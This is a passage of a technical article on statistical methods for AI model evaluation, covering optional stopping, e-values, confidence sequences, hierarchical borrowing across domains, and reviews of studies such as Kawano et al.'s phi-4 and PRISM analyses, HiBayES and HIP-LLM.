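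Both sides are right about the quantity they calculate. If success rates across domains follow the uniform prior, at least 95% of the domains that pass will have true rates above 80%, however often the evaluator looks. But if every domain has a true rate of exactly 80%, every pass is false, and the repeated looks nearly triple the number of passes. The disagreement is therefore about whether the prior describes the domains. An evaluator who isn't sure that it does can keep the Bayesian analysis and set its cut-offs by simulating the planned looks, as Huang and colleagues did.

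### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, built optstop, a tool that stops testing when an estimate is precise enough, instead of when a model passes. By default it uses a 97% credible interval (a range with a 97% posterior probability of containing the true value), which had to be less than 5 points wide in the tests. The tool can also stop when the interval is barely narrowing. It applies these rules to repeated attempts at one item and to groups of items, using a hierarchical model for the groups.

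The tests covered pass-or-fail, ordered and continuous scores, each at low, medium and high performance. A full run had 200 items with ten attempts at each, or 2,000 trials. Early stopping removed 57% to 97% of these trials, averaging 81%. The average score changed by 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the largest change was 2.2 points. Early stopping removed fewer trials for pass-or-fail scores (59% to 84%) than for continuous ones (93% to 97%).

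These percentages depend heavily on the ten attempts per item. An evaluator who planned only one attempt would have much less to cut, and Pilditch expects smaller savings from leaner designs. The intervals can also be too narrow. In a separate simulation of the pass-or-fail model, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

The tool is slower to stop at low scores than at high ones. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop, which allows more time to find a rare success. This makes sense when success means a dangerous capability, but in a customer-service test the rare event that matters is a failure. With a uniform prior and no hierarchical model, a perfect record would meet the 5-point requirement after 68 items, and a model that fails 2% of the time has a 25% chance of such a record.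 The evaluator can avoid this by scoring each serious error as 1 and everything else as 0.

### E-values and confidence sequences

Other methods keep their error guarantee whenever and however often the evaluator checks the results, and that guarantee doesn't depend on a prior. These methods are easiest to understand as betting.

An evaluator starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a domain's success rate is 80% or less. Each success multiplies the money by 0.90/0.80 = 1.125, and each failure multiplies it by 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. If the true rate is 80%, the average multiplier is

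0.80 × 1.125 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 1

so the bet is fair. At lower rates it loses money on average. An evaluator who becomes rich has therefore found evidence against the claim.

The amount of money is an *e-value*, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim is true. An *e-process* is a running series of e-values that keeps this property whenever the evaluator stops. By Ville's inequality, such a process has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the claim is true. The evaluator can therefore check the money after every item and pass the domain when it reaches $20.

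Reaching $20 takes 26 successes if there are no failures, and each failure adds about six more. In a domain with a true rate of 90%, the bet takes about 83 items on average to reach $20. A fixed test with 83 items has 80% power, while the bet reaches $20 within 83 items only about two thirds of the time. The bet can stop much earlier than the fixed test but can also take much longer.

A bet that is too large can keep an adequate domain from passing. At a true rate of 85%, which is also adequate, there are about 5.7 successes for every failure, but at this bet size it takes about 5.9 successes to recover the money lost on one failure. The money therefore tends to shrink over a long test, and the domain might never pass. The evaluator can adjust the bet as results come in, provided each bet is set before the next item is graded.

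An evaluator can build a *confidence sequence* by making such bets against every possible success rate at once. After each item, the interval contains the rates against which the evaluator has not yet reached $20. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true rate. This guarantee requires wider intervals. For normally distributed scores with a known variance, the sequence that Hait uses is at best about 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval from the same data.

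Predicted scores can recover some of the lost precision. *CELEUS* (2026) describes a method that predicts every item's score, grades the items where the prediction seems least reliable, and corrects for their unequal chances of selection. The method reached a target precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded items than the methods it was compared with. It still has to run the tested model on every item, so it reduces only the grading.

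### One guarantee or one for every domain

Hait shows that the number of guarantees can matter more than the choice of domains to sample. A company that wants only the average success rate over its traffic can draw each item's domain at random in proportion to traffic, treat the scores as a single stream, and compute one confidence sequence.

If it also wants an interval for each of J domains, all valid together, it needs J sequences, each with an error limit of α/J. It can then average their endpoints to get an interval for the overall score. Take the symmetric case, where the domains have equal traffic and equal variance, and N items are divided equally. If r(α) is the constant that sets an interval's width at error limit α, the half-widths for the overall score are

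one pooled sequence: r(α) / √N

J separate sequences: r(α/J) / √(N/J) = √J × r(α/J) / √N

A stricter error limit never makes r smaller, so separate guarantees widen the interval by a factor of at least √J. Width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so the same precision requires at least J times as many items. For twelve domains, √J is about 3.5. With the normal sequence above, the stricter error limit multiplies the width by a further 1.26 or so. The interval is then about 4.4 times as wide, and the same precision requires about 19 times as many items.

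Averaging the endpoints is so inefficient because it allows for all twelve estimates being wrong in the same direction. In a pooled stream, these errors mostly cancel. Hait notes that a method by Spertus, Sridhar and Stark combines evidence across domains more efficiently when only the overall average matters.

In a simulated comparison of two models over four domains, separate sequences needed a median of 4,520 paired items to show which model was better, while a pooled sequence needed 965. Hait also resampled published results for Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B on the 57 subjects of MMLU. With a separate sequence for each subject and equal weights, detecting a 9.8-point gap took a median of at least 30,385 paired items. MMLU has only 14,042 questions, but the data include results for each question under 100 different prompts.

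The pooled sequence doesn't test any single domain, so a company that makes a separate decision for each domain still needs that domain's own items. If the company limits the false-pass rate per domain, however, it can give each domain's sequence the full 5% instead of dividing the 5% by J.

### Choosing groups during the audit

All the methods so far assume that evaluators list the domains before testing. In practice, evaluators often notice a strange answer and look for more like it. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes to make this kind of search statistically valid.

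The auditor tests the claim that the model meets a limit in every group of queries that makes up more than a certain share of use. Each time, the auditor chooses any such group, using all earlier results, and then draws a random query from it. If the limit is a minimum success rate of 80%, the bet could double the auditor's money after a failure and multiply it by 0.75 after a success. If the claim is true, this bet is fair or unfavourable in every group, so the auditor can't gain an advantage by switching groups. Reaching $20 is therefore valid evidence that at least one group is below the limit.

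Five straight failures would be enough. In a group with a true success rate of 50%, the auditor would need about 15 items on average. The auditor loses money on items from good groups, so a poor search can use up the funds even if a failing group exists. Zhou and colleagues report that their tests sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations.

The result shows that at least one group fails, but doesn't establish which one or estimate how badly it fails. The auditor must also draw queries at random within the chosen group, because hand-picking the hardest ones would invalidate the guarantee.

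A second e-process tests the claim that the auditor's search will eventually settle on failing groups. Rejecting that claim means the model has passed this audit. Passing supports a conclusion about all groups only if the auditor would eventually have found any failing group, which is hard to establish for a team of human testers.

### Dropping a domain

Stopping tests in a failing domain is harmless if the domain stays in the report. Removing the domain from the report changes what the average describes. In the customer-service example with three domains, the traffic-weighted success rate is 88.5%. The model succeeds 60% of the time on contracts, and leaving them out raises the average to 91.7%. The higher figure is correct only if the company stops using the model for contracts.

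The dropped domain's results should also stay in any hierarchical model. If the evaluator removes every domain that does badly, the remaining domains vary less than the original set did. The estimated spread then shrinks, and the model pulls its estimate for the next weak domain more strongly up toward the average.

### Adding a domain late

The vemurafenib trial both closed and added cohorts. Daniells and colleagues report that the breast, ovarian and myeloma cohorts closed because recruitment was too slow, and their patients joined the group for all other cancers. Once that group had enough patients with the relevant diseases, the trial formed two new cohorts from it, one for anaplastic thyroid cancer and one for Erdheim–Chester disease and Langerhans'-cell histiocytosis.

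Splitting off a group into its own domain because of its size is much safer than splitting it off because of its results. Suppose an evaluator's "other" category contains ten small groups with five items each, all with a true success rate of 88%. There is a 70% chance that at least one group scores 60% or less. An evaluator who makes that group a new domain should test it on fresh items, because it was chosen for its low score on the old ones.

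Daniells and colleagues also used the simulations of a small fifth basket described earlier to compare analysing the new basket separately with letting it borrow information through EXNEX. They used the averaged cut-offs for this comparison.

| True situation | Result for the new basket | Separate | Borrowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug works in no basket | False passes | 10% | 5% |
| Drug works in all except the new one | False passes | 10% | 13% |
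| Drug works in all five | Power | 65% | 72% |

Borrowing reduced power when the drug worked in the new basket and in at most one other. Letting the existing baskets borrow from the new one changed their power by at most about 2 points when the drug failed in the new basket.

In further simulations with the new basket's response rate drawn at random, separate analysis led to more correct decisions in 22 of 36 comparisons, mostly when the baskets differed. Planning for the addition usually worked better than reusing the old cut-offs. The timing of the addition mainly affected power, but very small baskets could produce many false passes. The false-pass rate was 24% when the new basket had only two patients and the drug worked in all the others.

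A domain is often added late to an AI evaluation because of a new type of customer or a series of complaints, for example. The reason for adding it may also make it unlike the existing domains, so analyzing it separately is the safer default. This is usually practical, because it is easier to write more test items than to find more patients with a rare cancer.

### When the model changes

A new model version is harder to handle than a new domain because it changes what is being tested. Results from the old version don't count as results for the new one, so a running test can't simply continue.

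Suppose the bet described above has reached $15 when the developer replaces the model, and the new version's true success rate is exactly 80%. If the evaluator keeps the $15, the new version can pass with three straight successes, which it has a 51% chance of getting. Its chance of ever passing could be as high as 75%. To keep the 5% limit for the new version, the evaluator has to start again with $1. The same applies to a provider's unannounced updates, so evaluators should record the version with every result.

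Old results are still useful as predictions. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses earlier models' answers to predict which questions a new model will get right, then builds a confidence sequence that is valid even if the predictions are wrong. The interval narrows more slowly when the predictions are poor or when the test concentrates on a few questions. In some of the paper's experiments, choosing questions at random worked better than choosing them adaptively.

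Pilditch's tool instead lets the evaluator centre the prior on the previous version's score, which can lead to earlier stopping. With the default width, 10 to 20 items are usually enough to override a wrong prior. With a much narrower prior, a decline in the new version could go unnoticed for longer.

Frequent releases also create the same problem as multiple looks. If a developer tests ten versions that are all exactly at the limit, each with a 5% false-pass rate, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. A developer who wants to keep the chance of any false pass across the whole series to 5% could allow 2.5% for the first version, 1.25% for the next, and keep halving, but each later version would need more items.

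## What borrowing has achieved in evaluations of AI models

The best evidence on borrowing in AI evaluation comes from tests on real datasets in which every item already has a grade. Researchers compute the true domain means from the full dataset, then draw small samples and see how close each method's estimates come to those means. Statisticians who simulate trials can make a similar check because they choose the true response rates themselves.

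### Patients, speakers and fifty customers

In an early example, *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) estimated how accurate a medical prediction model is for small groups of patients, such as Black men aged 39 to 52. They fitted a statistical model to the medical model's scores, with terms for age, sex, race and other characteristics, and calculated each group's accuracy from the fit. The estimate for a small group therefore borrows information from groups that share its age range or race.

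Miller and colleagues tested borrowing on a simulated population of five million people and on 96,229 real hospital admissions of patients with diabetes. The gains were largest in the smallest groups. But when scores depended on combinations of characteristics, such as race with age, a statistical model that left out those combinations had a much larger error than direct estimates on one common accuracy measure, even in some of the larger groups. The researchers could detect this problem by checking how well each statistical model predicted held-out scores, and they recommend returning to direct estimates if no statistical model passes the check. Their intervals were also slightly too narrow.

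SureMap, by Khodak and colleagues, applies the same idea to several customers who use one AI model. In its model, a group's mean is the sum of an overall effect, an effect for each characteristic and an effect for their combination. The method sets the size of each kind of effect using Stein's formula, which estimates the total squared error without knowing the true means.

Khodak and colleagues tested a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained it on data from California and treated 50 other states and territories as customers. With a tenth of the data, sharing group averages between customers halved the average error in a typical state compared with direct estimates, but increased it in two states. A simpler shrinkage method usually reduced the error less but did not increase it in any state. In a second test, with a speech-recognition model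 and 20 clusters of recordings, SureMap reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in every cluster. Borrowing data from one other customer was enough to beat the best method that used a single customer's data.

These results are less reassuring for a very small domain. Khodak and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data because they couldn't establish those groups' true means. They also warn that shrinkage makes groups look more alike than they are, so a model can appear fairer than it is.

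### Thirty-four task types

Kawano and colleagues ran the most informative test on a language model, using phi-4's answers to 9,324 questions of 34 types from five benchmarks. They drew 100 samples, each containing a tenth of the questions (about 27 per type), and compared each method's estimates with phi-4's true accuracy.

Their full method, *prediction-powered taxonomy smoothing*, starts from each domain's tuned estimate, the version of prediction-powered inference that limits the harm from a poor predictor. It then pools those estimates with the model

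θᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + bᵢ + uᵢ

where xᵢ is the average prediction over all questions in domain i, bᵢ is an effect shared by all task types from the same benchmark, and uᵢ is what remains. The predictions therefore enter twice. On individual questions they make the domain's own estimate more precise, and as a domain average they give each domain its own centre to move towards.

The table adds one component at a time. The predictor is historical difficulty, the share of about 2,200 earlier models that answered a question correctly. The last column shows how many questions direct estimates would need to reach the same error, calculated by the method explained below.

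| Method | Typical error | Questions a direct estimate would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct estimate | 8.2 points | 930 |
| Pooling towards one centre | 8.0 points | 960 |
| Pooling the tuned estimates instead | 7.2 points | 1,170 |
| Adding a predicted centre for each domain | 6.1 points | 1,570 |
| Adding the benchmark effects | 5.9 points | 1,630 |

Pooling alone provides about as much information as 30 questions. The largest gain comes from the predicted centres, because a task type that was hard for earlier models is usually hard for phi-4 too. Grouping the task types by benchmark without predictions reduces the error only to 7.8 points.

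A predictor's accuracy on single questions is a poor guide to its value as a centre. Kawano and colleagues also tried the answers of two individual models, a small general-purpose one and a mathematics specialist, which predicted phi-4's answers to single questions about equally well. Adding predicted centres reduced the error from 8.0 to 7.1 points with the general model, but only from 7.8 to 7.5 with the specialist. The specialist is strong on mathematics and weak at following instructions, so its domain averages are inaccurate across whole benchmarks. The benchmark effects corrected part of this and reduced the error to 7.2 points, close to the general model's final 7.0. Kawano and colleagues expect that two AI judges that agree equally often with a human grader may also differ in how much they help.

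The best result depends on a record of thousands of earlier models' answers to the same questions, which many evaluators lack. A company that writes its own contract questions has no such record, although it could run one cheap model on every question. The study also tests only one language model.

Kawano and colleagues also excluded a task type in which phi-4 answered every question correctly. In each sample, they dropped any domain whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because its estimated sampling variance would be zero. This removed an average of 0.6 domains per sample. The study therefore doesn't show how the methods handle perfect scores, which an evaluator would particularly want to know.

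### From smaller errors to fewer items

The error of a direct estimate falls in proportion to the square root of the number of items. If borrowing multiplies the error by r, a direct estimate needs 1/r² times as many items to be equally accurate, so borrowing saves a fraction 1 − r² of the items. SureMap halved the error in a typical state, and a direct estimate would need four times as many items to do the same.

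When the sample is a sizeable part of a fixed set, the direct estimate improves faster than this, because its error reaches zero once the evaluator has graded everything. With n graded items out of N, the number needed is

N / [1 + r² × (N/n − 1)]

For phi-4, r is 5.94 / 8.19, or 0.725, so r² is 0.526 and N/n is 10. The direct estimate would need

9,324 / (1 + 0.526 × 9) ≈ 1,630 questions

The full method used 932 questions, a saving of about 700, or 43%. This is like having 48 questions per task type instead of 27. The formula fits the published results reasonably well. It predicts an error of 5.5 points for direct estimates from twice as many questions, and the actual error was 5.6.

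Borrowing accounts for only part of the saving. About 190 of the 700 questions saved come from the tuned estimates, which use historical difficulty without pooling. The percentage saved also shrinks as the sample grows, to about 30% when the evaluator grades a fifth of the questions and 23% when the evaluator grades three tenths.

If an expert needed ten minutes to grade each item, the saving would be about 115 hours, but expert-graded items rarely have such a long record of results from earlier models.

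Two designs with the same average error can differ in how safe their decisions are. In the earlier example with seven domains at 88% and one at 52%, partial pooling reduced the total squared error by 27%. By the formula for large domains, this is equivalent to testing 34 items per domain instead of 25. But with pooling, the weak domain passed a 70% threshold 16% of the time, whereas it would pass only about 2% of the time if tested separately with 34 items.

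### Sixty-three kinds of conversation

Kawano and colleagues' other test treats the PRISM conversations as the traffic of a single service that sends each request to one of 21 language models. The goal is to estimate users' average satisfaction in each of 63 domains, one for each combination of language model and conversation type. A tenth of the ratings comes to about 108 per domain.

One predictor was an AI judge, a small OpenAI model that estimated each user's rating from the conversation. Scoring all 68,371 replies cost about six dollars. The judge's estimates had a correlation of only 0.40 with individual ratings, but their domain averages had a correlation of 0.93 with the true domain averages, because errors on individual replies largely cancel. The other predictors were the reply's length, whether it answered the opening message, and whether the user chose it over the alternatives.

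Direct estimates had a typical error of 2.5 points on the 100-point scale. The table shows the error of the other methods.

| Predictors | Tuned, no pooling | Pooled | Pooled with taxonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI judge | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| AI judge and facts about the reply | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The best method used 6,837 ratings and was as accurate as direct estimates from about 15,700. Its intervals narrowed most where data were scarce. In the quarter of domains with the least data, they shrank from 15 points to 7, and tuning alone accounts for only 3 points of that drop.

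These gains may not carry over to an ordinary customer-service model. Users rated the replies they chose much higher than the others, so the choice is probably a strong predictor of the ratings. Most deployed services show only one reply, so their operators would have no record of such choices. With the judge alone, the best error was 1.9 points.

### Choosing how much to smooth

The taxonomy reduced the error when the judge was the only predictor and increased it when the other facts were available. An evaluator who doesn't know the true means can't directly tell whether the taxonomy helped, so Kawano and colleagues developed a validation score that estimates each method's error from the graded sample.

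The evaluator holds out each fifth of a domain's graded items in turn and compares its average with the method's estimate from the rest. Without a correction, the average squared difference (the naive score) is far too high, because the held-out averages are also noisy. With 25 graded items in a domain, each fifth has only five, and at a success rate of 80% their average has a standard error of 18 points. A method with a true error of 6 points would therefore appear to have an error of 19.

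Part of this noise shows up as differences among the five held-out averages. An adjustment published earlier by Dong and Li removes that part, and also accounts for any tendency of the fitted estimates to move with the held-out averages. But all five parts come from the same sample. If the sampled items happened to be easy, all five averages tend to be too high, and comparing them with one another can't reveal this error. Methods that stay close to the direct estimate then look better than they are, because they share its error.

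Kawano and colleagues correct for this by adding

2 × Cov(direct estimate, method's estimate) − d

where d is the sampling variance of the direct estimate. For the direct estimate itself, the covariance is d, so the correction adds d to its score. For a method that ignores the domain's own items, the covariance is zero, and the correction subtracts d. For plain partial pooling with a weight of γ on the domain's own score, the covariance is about γd, so the correction is (2γ − 1) × d.

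They compared this score with the naive score and with two procedures that split the same number of ratings into fitting and checking samples. Each procedure chose among seven methods in 100 repeated samples.

| Procedure | True error of the chosen method | Reported error, relative to the true error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected score | 1.54 | 1.07 times |
| Naive score | 1.53 | 4.00 times |
| Half for fitting, half for checking | 1.56 | 2.59 times |
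| 80% for fitting, 20% for checking | 1.68 | 3.54 times |

The naive score works just as well for choosing a method, so an evaluator who only wants to choose doesn't need the correction. The correction is useful for reporting the size of the error. An evaluator who believes the typical error is 6 points when it is 1.5 might pay for thousands of unnecessary ratings.

Results from a single sample can still be misleading. In the sample that Kawano and colleagues work through, the corrected score ranked all seven methods correctly but put the winner's error at 1.1 points, compared with an average of 1.5 over all 100 samples. Some underestimation is likely whenever an evaluator picks the method with the lowest estimated error.

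### HiBayES and very small samples

The UK AI Security Institute has released a software package for hierarchical models of evaluation results. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe multilevel models on the logit scale in *HiBayES*. An AI model's ability in each domain varies around its overall ability, and its ability in each subdomain varies around its ability in that domain. They say the estimates are reliable even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. The institute's web summary of *HiBayES* also says the framework reduces the amount of data needed, but doesn't say by how much.

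The published examples don't test either claim. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempts 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The hierarchical model estimates success rates of 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, with 95% intervals of 44–49% and 83–85%. With so much data, ordinary intervals from the same numbers would be almost identical. Luettgau and colleagues say the conventional error bars are too narrow, but they compare one-standard-error bars with 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide by definition.

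Another example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 items each. The estimated differences are similar to those from conventional tests. The example with little data uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts by each model at each task. This gives 11,650 attempts, so data are scarce only for individual tasks. Most tasks were either always solved or never solved. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a shared beta distribution, fitted this pattern much better than an ordinary binomial model. This result is useful for anyone analysing agent tests, but it doesn't show how accurate the domain estimates are when there are few items.

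With small samples, the priors in these examples could distort the estimates. For the coding and reasoning domains, the prior on the between-domain spread is a half-normal with a scale of 0.1 logits, which puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 logits, but the two domains are 1.8 logits apart. Thousands of items easily outweigh this prior. If the evaluator had only 20 items in each domain, with 9 successes in coding and 17 in reasoning, a rough calculation suggests that the same priors would move the estimates from 45% and 85% to about 63% and 65%, and a reader would conclude that the model is about equally good at both.

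Evaluators can choose a wider prior, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before using it. With only two domains, however, the choice of prior largely determines the result.

### HIP-LLM and a range of priors

When a prior is disputed, evaluators can use many priors and report how much the answer changes. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model called HIP-LLM. Subdomains of the same domain, such as Python and C++ within coding, borrow from one another, but there is no borrowing across domains. The reasoning is that coding and law require different skills, so failures in one are weak evidence about the other.

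Within a domain, each subdomain's success rate comes from a beta distribution with mean μ and strength ν. For given values of these two,

estimate = (successes + μν) / (items + ν)

so ν is a number of imaginary items and μ is their success rate. Both have priors of their own, and the evaluator gives the settings of those priors as ranges. The result is a lower and an upper limit for each posterior probability.

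The paper gives the example of an assessor who expects a success rate between 80% and 90% in reasoning, and who gives that belief as much weight as 30 to 100 observations. In the paper's benchmark data, this belief would be wrong for GPT-4o on RACE-H, a set of reading-comprehension questions in the reasoning domain, where it scored 55%. The three other models scored 82% to 86% on RACE-H, and GPT-4o scored 91% on the other reasoning benchmark.

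Suppose an evaluator had graded only 20 RACE-H answers and found 11 correct. With μ at 0.8 and ν at 30, the estimate is (11 + 24) / 50, or 70%. With μ at 0.9 and ν at 100, it is (11 + 90) / 120, or 84%. Comparing the two shows that the verdict depends on the prior, which the evaluator could not see from a single estimate. But even the lower estimate is 15 points above the true score, because every prior in the range was too optimistic. In the full model, the results would also revise μ and ν, which should lower both estimates. With only two subdomains in each domain, the revised ν would again depend heavily on its prior.

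HIP-LLM also weights each domain by how often people use it and converts success rates into the probability of completing a run of future tasks without a failure. If the tasks are independent and the success rate p is known, the probability of n successes in a row is pⁿ, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict the method to tasks that start in a fresh session, because a mistake that stays in an agent's memory can cause others.

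### The missing count of false passes

Miller et al., Khodak et al. and Kawano et al. compare their estimates with known true means, but they mostly average the errors over groups or domains. None of them reports how often a domain below a required standard would pass. Trial statisticians such as Chu and Yuan do count these mistakes, and borrowing has performed worst on this measure.

The phi-4 results allow a rough guess at the size of the problem. Pooling with predicted centres reduced the squared error of the tuned estimates by about a third. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, the average weight on a domain's own estimate is then about 0.67. Suppose phi-4's true accuracy in one domain were 70%, although earlier models' results pointed to 95%. The pooled estimate would average

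0.67 × 70% + 0.33 × 95% ≈ 78%

If the company passed every domain with an estimate of at least 80%, this domain would pass about 36% of the time. With the tuned estimate alone, it would pass about 9% of the time.

The predicted centres are therefore most dangerous when a failure is new, such as when an update damages an ability that earlier versions had. If earlier models had failed in the same domain, the predicted centre would be low, which would help evaluators detect the failure.

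Researchers could measure this directly by planting a failure. They would pick one task type, change enough of phi-4's correct answers to wrong ones to bring its true accuracy below a limit, and leave the earlier models' answers alone. They would then draw many samples and count how often each method wrongly passes that task type, repeating the test for every task type and for both small and large shortfalls. Kawano and colleagues have published their code and the table of answers, so the test would mainly require computing time. Their 100 samples would be too few, because a false-pass rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. With 2,000 samples, the margin would be about 1 point.
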